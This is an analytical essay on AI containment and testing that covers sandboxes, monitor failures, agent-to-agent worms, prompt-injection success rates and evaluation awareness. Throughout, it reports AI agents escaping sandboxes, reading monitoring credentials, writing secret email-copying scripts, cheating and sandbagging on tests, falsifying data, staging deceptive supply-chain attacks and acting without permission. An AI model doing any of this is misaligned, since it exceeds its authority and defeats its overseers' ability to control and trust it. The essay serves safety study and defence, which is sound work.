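RAND's researchers concluded that security against the most capable attackers would take much more investment over several years. Recent incidents suggest that even lower levels of security are hard to achieve. In October 2026 a team of friendly hackers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat service, through flaws in other companies' products. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz called this the scariest hack of the week. He had earlier reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug. Reading a company's messages is far short of copying its weights, but a thief could learn from them who has access and how the defences work.

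The aims also conflict over how widely to use a model. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and a company lets only one gigabyte a day leave the machines that store them. A spy would need 1,000 days to copy everything, and so would an AI system trying to smuggle out its own weights, so this is one of the few measures that work the same way against both. But a company with millions of customers has to send out far more data, and may run copies in many data centres. Mowshowitz thinks nobody could protect a model from a determined state if the model were spread across the three largest cloud services. Keeping its most capable model in one building would be safer, but the company would earn less from it.

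RAND's scale is also incomplete for someone worried about the model itself, since a developer might keep out every foreign spy and still be unable to contain its own AI agents.

### Agreement without a shared reason

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had made the case for cooperation years before these incidents. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), they criticised the division of AI ethics into one camp that studies present harms and another that studies distant ones. They thought researchers should pay more attention to the connections between the two, since choices about today's systems affect what people can do about later ones.

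In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on selected AI policies that benefit both, while each keeps its own outlook. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who observed that people can agree on a decision without agreeing on the principle behind it. For example, some people want to protect endangered species out of duty to nature, while others hope that a rare plant will yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same law.

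Such agreements have become easier because safety researchers are less attached to any single solution. Many now favour defence in depth because they accept that every alignment technique can fail, as Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Someone who thinks alignment is the central problem can therefore support a sandbox as another layer. Qinghua Lu, a member of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, similarly wants safeguards that cover both the AI and the system around it, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

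Something like this alliance formed in American politics after the Hugging Face break-in. The writer Jasmine Sun described on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* how public anger about data centres merged with worries about misaligned agents. Many on the left had distrusted safety researchers because they saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley circle as the companies. By September, the senator Bernie Sanders and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson were both giving the subject attention, although they agree on little else.

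People's estimates of existential risk do not determine which measures they support. An opinion article in CyberScoop accepts that people may face a rival more cunning than themselves, yet says that trying to make AI moral is futile and recommends making it secure. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, worries relatively little about extinction but supports a pause in AI development. In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, he told Shapira that he fears a few companies will gain too much power and leave the public enfeebled.

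When people agree on what to do but not on why, their agreement covers only the cases they discussed. When they meet a new case, or have to decide whether they have done enough, they rely on their own reasons and may reach opposite answers.

### How much is enough

Kapoor and Narayanan can be satisfied with security that keeps serious accidents rare and lets people recover from them. Companies could then keep developing AI while they improve their defences, as airlines kept flying while they learned from crashes. Christiano needs security that holds against a system capable of overthrowing a government, because the damage might be irreparable. He would slow development until companies reach that standard. Kapoor and Narayanan also want to influence the pace of development, but through governance standards, without a general halt.

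The two standards require different evidence. A company can show that it has few accidents by counting them. That method doesn't work for takeovers, so the company would have to show that its safeguards are unlikely to fail together against a system it has not yet built. Dung and Mai ask whether alignment techniques fail in the same ways, which matters much more for the second standard than for the first.

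### What to fund next

Kapoor and Narayanan would fund containment and defences against specific attacks. Christiano also supports better security, but he runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical approach to alignment in case present methods fail. He puts the approach's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Research with those odds is well worth funding for someone who thinks rapid development is likely to lead to AI takeover, but not for someone who thinks better sandboxes will suffice.

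Casper would stop funding research into aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. This follows from his fear of concentrated power, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence would do whatever its owners wanted. Security raises a milder form of the same problem. Strong protection of model weights keeps a powerful system away from criminals, but also in the hands of a few companies.

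The different sides could more easily agree to pay for gathering information, even though each may expect it to support its own view. Saxe wants a new organisation to track how criminals and hostile states use AI, because he knows of no friendly government that does so. He says donors would fund it, but that the hard part is finding someone who understands AI, security and statistical forecasting. In their 2025 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan made reducing uncertainty a leading goal of policy, and Christiano wants more transparency from companies.

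### What to do when a measure fails

After a failure, Kapoor and Narayanan would make the company pay for the harm, improve its containment and check why its staff had not used known precautions. Christiano would do the same, but he sees such failures as part of an escalating conflict between people and the systems they train. He describes the available fixes as promising but partial, and says developers may have to slow down or stop.

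The incidents cannot easily settle this disagreement, because both sides expected something like them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect visible trouble while AI is too weak to cause disaster. Christiano says the summer's events are roughly what people might see shortly before something very bad. In terms of probability,

odds after the incident = odds before × P(incident | Christiano is right) / P(incident | Kapoor and Narayanan are right).

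If an incident like this was 80% likely under each view, the fraction is 1 and the incident gives nobody a reason to change sides. Later events could be more informative. Kapoor and Narayanan's view would become less plausible if agents got good at hiding their actions before companies could reliably detect them, or if larger break-ins followed despite the new safeguards. Several years of more capable agents without more serious incidents would count against Christiano's view, provided that independent monitors could show they were not missing any.

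Small failures can be just as hard to interpret. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. A security team could close the case after confirming that no email had been copied, while an alignment researcher would want to know why the agent wrote the scripts. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. If so, a measure against outside attackers had created a new problem inside the model that a better sandbox would not fix.

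Deciding in advance what counts as a failure can limit such disputes. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a standard for military systems that does not depend on the machine's intentions. The people responsible must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain any consequential action outside the system's authority, within the time the mission allows. In the article's example, an operator orders an AI system to stop redirecting shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps issuing changes through another service. Control has failed by this standard, whether the cause is a programming error or deliberate resistance.

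The author proposes that operators practise for this under stress. They would withdraw the system's authority everywhere at once, check independent records to confirm that it had stopped, and show that they could continue essential work without it. Kapoor and Narayanan could support such a drill as good engineering, and Christiano as practice for an emergency. Operators would still have to decide when to switch the system back on. After an ordinary fault, repairing and testing it might be enough. Someone who suspects that the system resisted deliberately would also want to know whether it behaved well in the test only because people were watching.

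## Whether containment still works as systems grow more capable

Kapoor and Narayanan expect containment to keep working if companies invest in it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to get past any barrier that leaves it useful. Judging between these views requires knowing whether developers strengthen their barriers as fast as AI systems get better at finding flaws, and whether success with today's agents is evidence about far more capable ones. Developers could stay ahead for years without answering the second question, because their barriers would have been tested only against attacks that existing systems could devise.

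### A system that only answers questions

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University examined a very strict form of containment, an "Oracle AI" that does nothing except answer questions. They considered it because the general problem of making a superintelligence safe had proved harder than expected, and they saw no strong reason to think AI would stop at human level. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

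An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could still affect the world if it had the wrong goals, through anyone who trusted its answers and acted on them. If it designed a drug that chemists did not fully understand, for example, they would have to decide whether to make it. An operator can reduce this influence by allowing only short answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among 1,000 options carries about ten. But this limit also makes the system much less useful. Today's agents, which run programs and browse the web, have far more freedom than the oracle Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about.

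### What the computability argument proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published in 2021, argue that containment is impossible in principle. They call a system containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, a program that always finishes and correctly says whether any given program, with any given input, will harm people. The proof that no such checker exists is short:

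1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, and then does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people if, and only if, *T* eventually stops.
3. The checker could therefore tell us whether *T* ever stops, for every *T* and *I*.
4. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. So the checker cannot exist.

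The definition of "containable" requires the strategy to allow everything harmless. A barrier that blocks every action therefore fails the definition even though it prevents harm, and so does a cautious checker that sometimes blocks a harmless action. The theorem rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but it does not show that a superintelligence could escape from a particular sandbox or that nobody could prove a particular system safe.

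The paper's "busy beaver" example illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a very small program that writes as many marks as possible before it stops. No general method can identify busy beavers, and when Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, about 40 candidates with five internal states remained unresolved. But in 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case by combining partial methods with individual proofs.

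*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the impossibility result for arbitrary systems but argues that developers can choose which systems to build. If every component provably finishes its work, so does any finite combination of them. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers therefore always stops, and somebody could in principle check its answer to every possible input. This is infeasible in practice because an input of 1,000 characters at eight bits each has 2^8000 possible values, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

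Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is a filter that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. This works for any model that is certain to stop. An agent may never stop, because it calls the model in a loop, but a limit on the number of steps ensures that it does. The hard part, as they acknowledge, is writing the filter's rule. Nobody has a rule that reliably separates harmful plans from harmless ones.

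Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to provably safe programs. They note that safety proofs exist only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence that helped with epidemics or climate change would need information about the whole world. Their theorem does not establish this claim about which systems people will want.

### The price of isolation

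Containment is easy if people don't mind losing the system's benefits. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio signals, and MIRI accepts that deep burial would work. Some alignment researchers have looked for ways to contain a system while keeping some of its benefits. One proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, so that it learned little about the people it might otherwise manipulate. A strict sandbox could also deny it a network, a clock and any source of randomness, leaving it few ways to learn about its surroundings.

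This approach would limit performance on some tasks, though some supporters claim the loss would be almost nothing, which may be true for proving theorems. A system asked to cure cancer needs to know a great deal about human biology, and one asked to design better computer chips needs to know how existing factories work. The problems given to the system would also reveal something about the people who wrote them.

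Commercial practice has moved towards wider access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, because its developers get more done that way. It would have refused to do this a year earlier. Anthropic says that better training has made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing. If the possible damage grows tenfold, the chance of a failure must fall tenfold to keep the average loss the same.

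Users also weaken barriers that get in their way. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked permission before each risky step, and users approved about 93% of the requests. The more requests they saw, the less attention they paid to each one. Anthropic then added a sandbox where the agent could work without asking, which cut requests by 84%. In this case, a firmer barrier made the product both safer and more convenient.

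### Tests of existing sandboxes

Many sandboxes rely on a virtual machine, software that imitates a complete computer so that programs inside it cannot directly reach the real one. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) says this "won't work" and cites a test in which the security company Trail of Bits had an agent running GPT-5.6-Cyber try to break out of such machines. The tester had suspected that the agent would succeed, and "the frequency and manner of its success removed all doubt." Trail of Bits concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent skilled at hacking, because the machine exposes too much code to attack. Even a display adds code in which an agent may find a flaw.

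Firecracker, a virtual machine built to expose as little code as possible, contained the agent better, according to a Trail of Bits passage that a reader quotes under Schneier's note. The agent froze the computer by using flaws in the Linux operating system but did not escape, though the tester warned that it might have with more time. Another reader says that one flaw the agent found in QEMU, a widely used emulator, was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed. Much of the weakness therefore came from features that developers could remove, and removing them may improve a sandbox's security more than one new generation of models improves an agent's ability to escape. A test of one model at one time cannot show whether that advantage would last.

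Anthropic's experience seems to point the other way. The company says that the established isolation software in its products has been dependable, and that the weakest parts were those it built itself. But Anthropic was mostly describing ordinary use, in which even a weak barrier can hold for a long time because nobody is trying to break it, whereas Trail of Bits had an agent attack the barrier on purpose.

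The Hugging Face break-in is harder to use as evidence. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which suggests considerable skill, but the security researcher Thomas Ptacek believes that an open-weight model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could have escaped from most networks in the same way. According to Willison, Ptacek thinks people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had sounder sandboxes. If Ptacek is right, the incident shows how weak one barrier was but provides little evidence of how agents would fare against a strong one.

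TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* also blames poor construction. The chief executive of the software company Coder wrote it and has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right that buyers have no agreed way to tell a good sandbox from a bad one. He recommends a scoring scheme, published in March 2026, that rates seven parts of a sandbox from 0 to 4, including its network limits and its handling of passwords. A part scores 0 if nothing enforces the limit, 1 if the agent can ignore it, 2 if the agent cannot bypass it from inside but an operator could change it, and 3 if the core of the operating system enforces it irreversibly. Structural limits score 4.

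Such scores would help customers avoid the worst products. They describe how a limit works but don't measure how long it would withstand a capable attacker. The agent that froze the computer running Firecracker exploited flaws in the core of the operating system, on which a limit with a score of 3 relies. To find out whether barriers are keeping up, testers could give each new model the same amount of time to attack a fixed set of sandboxes, then repeat the test with each year's best sandboxes.

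### Agents that influence one another

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a problem that a stronger sandbox for each agent might not solve. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) starts from the message board that OpenAI's agents set up. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green stresses that these agents were in separate sandboxes, yet left instructions that changed what other agents did. An agent could influence the others without escaping its sandbox, by writing to a service they all used.

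Green compares this with a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. A worm that spread between AI agents would need a message that takes control of an agent, and an agent that passes the message on. The message could travel through email, shared documents or workplace chat between personal assistants that different people set up independently. OpenAI's alignment researchers have found that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, but Green says nobody has yet seen such an attack in the real world.

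Whether a message of this kind spreads depends on how many new agents each affected agent recruits on average. Suppose each one writes to 50 others. If 1% of the recipients obey, each agent recruits 0.5 others, and an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches about two in total. If 3% obey, each recruits 1.5, and the tenth round alone adds about 58 agents. These figures are invented, but they show how a failure rate that looks tolerable for one agent can be dangerous for a network of them.

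Blocking all communication would stop the spread, but it would also prevent much of the work that people want agents to do. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, recommends limiting what an agent may do with a service as well as which services it can reach. In its example, an agent had permission to use a booking system, but nothing restricted whose reservations it could act on. CoSAI also recommends that an agent's authority shrink whenever it delegates work to another agent. That would limit the damage a hijacked agent could do, although it could still misuse the authority it had.

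### Two layers and 1,200 attempts

Suppose a developer combines a sandbox with a monitoring system, and each misses 1% of harmful attempts. If their misses are unrelated, the share that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the message board. If each made one attempt, the chance of at least one breach would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1200 ≈ 11%.

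Now suppose that whatever defeats the sandbox also defeats the monitoring. The second layer adds nothing, 1 attempt in 100 gets through, and the chance of a breach is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^1200 ≈ 99.999%.

The incidents cast doubt on the assumption that layers of security fail independently. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had read credentials for the company's monitoring tool, so the containment failure also put monitoring at risk. Anthropic weakened monitoring when it strengthened containment, because the virtual machine that confined its Cowork assistant also kept out the security software that corporate customers use to watch their computers. Administrators could retrieve activity logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these do not replace live monitoring.

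The attempts were not independent either. One agent could take the first step of an attack and leave a note for another agent, which took the second step, even if neither could have completed the attack alone.

The calculation also treats each attempt as having an independent chance of success. This is reasonable for a monitor that sometimes misjudges behaviour, but a flaw in a sandbox is either there or not. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the sandbox has a flaw these agents can find and use. If all 1,200 agents are equally good at finding and using it, the chance of a breach stays near 1%, but if one gets out, the rest can follow. The risk depends mostly on whether any of them can find the flaw, which depends on their skill and how long they have to look.

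A sandbox's good record against today's agents is limited evidence that it will contain more capable ones. If it stops all of 10,000 independent attempts by today's agents, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate for those agents is below about 0.03%. That limit does not apply to an agent that can recognise a flaw the others overlooked. Failures are more informative, because a sandbox that cannot contain today's agents will almost certainly not contain better ones.

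Some flaws take little skill to find. According to Green, OpenAI rebuilt the crashed package service in July without patching a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks. Patching quickly can stop agents of any ability from exploiting known flaws, but it doesn't protect against flaws that only the agent has found.

### A sandbox designed for a hostile system

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes that the contained system may be trying to escape. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026) that only a year earlier some people had dismissed such work as guarding against "a sci-fi eventuality".

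In an ordinary virtual machine, the confined program often shares a processor with the software that controls it, and small traces such as how long an operation takes can reveal what that software is doing. Guillotine gives the model and the control side separate processor cores and memory. The control side can pause the model, read its memory or cut its power, and all of the model's network and disk use must go through it. The model also cannot create new executable code in its own memory, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself. Mickens and colleagues want the control software to be simple enough to prove mathematically that it is free of certain kinds of errors.

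If these barriers fail, operators can isolate the model in increasingly severe ways. They can restrict its inputs and outputs, cut off all its communication while they examine it, or switch off the machines and disconnect the cables. Beyond that, they can damage the cables so that somebody must replace them by hand or, at the most severe level, destroy the installation by fire, flooding or other means. The system goes offline automatically if the control console and the processors lose contact with each other.

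Seven administrators share control. Five must agree to loosen any restriction, but three can tighten one. This protects against a model that persuades only some of them. If the model had an independent 10% chance of persuading each administrator, its chance of persuading at least five would be about 1 in 5,700. If the same argument worked on either all of them or none, the model's chance would be 10%.

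The design partly addresses Green's problem as well. A Guillotine system identifies itself to every computer it contacts and refuses connections from other Guillotine systems. Two models might still exchange messages through an ordinary website, unless the control software detected the exchange.

Mickens and colleagues leave open how to recognise dangerous behaviour. They treat the detector as a "black box" that receives information from the rest of the system. They suggest several existing techniques for it, but the difficulty is the same one that Melo and colleagues met with their filter. Guillotine would give the detector much to observe and provide strong ways to act on its output, but could do little if the detector worked poorly.

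Mickens and colleagues do not report building or testing their design, and they describe their discussion of future systems as necessarily speculative. The design covers models in use after training, but the trouble at OpenAI began during training. The design would also cost more to run than ordinary sandboxes, so they propose that governments require it for the riskiest models, inspect the hardware in person, and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

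### Two standards for a fix

Security engineers expect a fix for a known flaw to work every time. For example, one common flaw lets attackers run database commands by typing them into a website form. Engineers would not consider this flaw fixed if the repair blocked only 99.99% of those commands, because an attacker could keep trying until one got through. This standard applies to individual fixes, not to whole systems, which no sensible engineer claims are perfectly secure.

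Model developers usually report how often attacks succeed. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, Anthropic says that first attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in one benchmark. When attackers could make 100 attempts and adapt as they went, they succeeded 5–6% of the time.

Boris Cherny of Anthropic has since claimed that the company had "largely solved" prompt injection in practice. The chart he posted with the claim gives Claude Opus 5 a failure rate of 2% when attackers have 15 attempts. If each group of 15 attempts is independent of the others, the attacker's chances are even after *k* groups, where

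0.98^*k* = 0.5, so *k* ≈ 34.3.

That is about 515 attempts, which a program could make quickly. The true number could be higher if some tasks are nearly immune and others are easy to attack, or lower if attackers learn from their failures.

An average also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. In a February 2026 test, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but told it to send login details outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 trials. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's surroundings would have helped, such as blocking the outgoing message or keeping the login details out of reach.

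The statistical standard is still useful where no complete fix exists. A model that resists 99.9% of attacks is much better than one that resists half of them, particularly if staff notice repeated attempts and intervene. But relying on such a rate is a mistake where a single successful attack would be disastrous. Anthropic similarly says that defences in the model cannot be the only protection, because they will never work every time.

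Even firm limits can have gaps. Another attacker got data out of Cowork through one of Anthropic's own services, which the sandbox had to allow for the product to function. The sandbox worked as designed, and Anthropic closed the gap by checking more strictly which account the data was going to. A firm limit can stop a known attack every time, but its designers can overlook other attacks, and more capable systems will be better at finding them.

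### Systems outside the barrier

A developer's sandbox cannot contain open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without restrictions. Schneier argues in his July 2026 essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts to control AI are therefore futile and that governments should concentrate on defence. He says that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rivals its American competitors, and that any remaining American lead is "only a few months' worth".

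Schneier does not say how he measured the lead, and the lag could differ between abilities. One could measure the lag in hacking as the time between the first closed model and the first open model to complete the same set of attacks. The software around the models would need to be comparable. According to Schneier, the Czech company Aisle reproduced the flaw-finding results of Anthropic's Mythos with a smaller, cheaper model and more elaborate software. If so, comparing the models alone would make the lag look longer than it is.

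Containment can still prevent harm, so calling it futile goes too far. A sandbox at OpenAI could have prevented a break-in at Hugging Face, regardless of what models other people were running. The largest developers also tend to have new capabilities first and to have the computing power to run thousands of agents at once. Their containment measures can prevent accidents with these systems while others learn what the systems can do.

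If a developer finds that its newest model can break out of common virtual machines, and open models are four months behind, the companies that rely on those machines have about four months to replace or repair them before open models can do the same.

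## What testing before release can show about catastrophic risk

A developer can warn other companies about a new model's abilities only if testing has revealed them. People also want tests to show that a model is too weak to help with a serious attack, or that it will follow its instructions. These conclusions need different evidence, and a test can establish one but be of little use in judging the others.

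### Can, cannot and will not

A test gives its strongest evidence when a model does something dangerous, because one genuine success proves that the model can do it. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its attempts.

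Even so, the result applies only to the conditions of the test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in its router let the models skip part of the attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

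A model may also pass a test by cheating. The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* that all five models in AISI's earlier study of hacking tests cheated, GPT-5.4 most often (in 14.1% of runs). Testers therefore need to check how a model reached its answer before concluding that it has the skill.

Showing that a model cannot do something is harder than showing that it can, because a model may fail for reasons that have little to do with its ability. GPT-6 Astra, an older model that also beat Zero Energy, took a median of 42.6 hours to do so. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, it would have counted at least half of those successes as failures. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power changes both what models appear able to do and how fast AI appears to be improving. A model may also underperform deliberately,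 which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do this undetected when told to.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI calls a model "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company tightened security while still uncertain, and by early September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. If it had waited for proof, the model would have been under weaker security for those weeks.

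Pre-release testing provides the weakest support for the conclusion that a model will not do something dangerous, because that conclusion covers every situation the model may encounter and testers can try only some of them.

### Two tests that ranked the models differently

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether models would attack systems outside their assigned task. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that service in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

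AISI tested a similar tendency in a simulation. It gave models difficult hacking challenges, told them that earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though somebody had left internet access on by accident. The models could not harm a real system because other AI models generated the response to every command. AISI had switched off the models' cyber filters.

Some models responded with a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented people to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

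Astra therefore looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test and more dangerous in AISI's. Astra's greater hacking skill may explain part of this, since the percentages count completed attacks. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in several kinds of unauthorised attack activity more often than the older models. Its good behaviour around one forbidden service evidently did not carry over to a different opportunity to break the rules.

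The instructions also made a large difference. In AISI results that OpenAI published in early September, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is also well below the 29.2% that AISI published later that month, so none of these figures is a fixed property of the model.

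Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval even after recognising that no person had written it. The test does not show what Astra would have done if somebody had said no.

### No failures in 300 runs

Suppose a model completes 300 test runs without a failure. If it fails at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest rate that the testers cannot exclude at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

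(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

If a model completes *n* test runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is approximately 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the model might therefore still fail about 1% of the time, which would mean 10,000 failures over a million uses. Testers would need about three million clean runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. These figures assume that the test runs resemble real use.

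Apollo Research's work on Astra shows that a small test can easily miss a rare fault. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had about a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. At the same rate, a million such tasks would produce about 1,700 cases. Apollo then did another 20,000 runs with a prompt that explained the harm false data would do. It found no falsification in those runs, but that result is still compatible with up to 150 cases in a million.

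OpenAI ran a larger test on 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents. It kept each conversation unchanged except for the final step, which Astra produced, and used an automated monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. Serious cases could include deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest level, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

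That highest level is the closest to what people fear in a loss of control. Finding no cases in 54,218 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 55 in a million, provided that the monitor would detect such a plan. If ordinary coding work would never give a model a reason or an opportunity to carry out such a plan, millions more of these tasks would add little evidence.

*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, rejects broad claims about alignment that rest on counts of how often a model oversteps in everyday tasks. The criticism is sound when the concern is that a model might act on a rare, deliberate plan. The counts are still useful for comparing two models in routine work, and a company can reasonably choose the one with half as many serious flags.

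If a single failure could be irreversible, no practical number of test runs without a failure would be enough. The developer would need some other reason for confidence, such as good evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause such a failure.

### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that the rate at which a model mentioned being tested in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. In Apollo's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra, the rate was 41.1% at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 had reached 27.7% at high effort. The 2025 figures come from different tests, so they do not give an exact rate of growth. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that it was either aligned or misaligned.

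Evaluation awareness changes the calculation for 300 clean runs. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the runs it failed to recognise then say anything about its behaviour elsewhere:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Informative runs out of 300 | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1% |
| Half | 150 | 2% |
| 99% | 3 | 63% |

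Testers do not know which row applies, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. If a later model mentioned tests less often, the tests might have become more realistic, or the model might have stopped writing down its suspicions.

Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026, AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

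A model that recognizes a test can also look more dangerous than it is. In the supply-chain simulation, Astra often considered that it might be in a fake environment, and it sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that nobody can get hurt, the 29.2% overstates the danger. But other developers' models have wrongly decided that parts of a real environment were simulated and then exceeded their limits. AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

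OpenAI's use of real coding tasks partly addresses this problem. To check how convincing the replays were, the company had another AI model compare each replay with the original and pick the real one. The judge chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Astra still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% for the mixture of models that did the original work. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either Astra or Sol mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra's advantage in this test therefore does not depend on the tasks in which it mentioned being tested.

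### Harm before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that companies cannot rely on tests before release. An agent used internally could sabotage the company's research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it, and some of this could happen during training. METR pointed out that society requires strict precautions from people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology long before they deploy anything. It also objected to companies developing models in secret, because the public then bears a risk it doesn't know about and hasn't agreed to.

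The incidents of 2026 support METR's argument about timing, since they happened during training and testing. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for models with "Critical" capability. The development requirement is hard to apply because a company learns which category a model belongs to by testing it after it has been at least partly trained.

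In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company meanwhile used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

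OpenAI also made new models pass alignment tests before its staff could use them. Its formal framework for complying with Californian and European law is narrower. It covers models OpenAI has released, and internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

Tests just before release can still change what a company does. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. Jain said it also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

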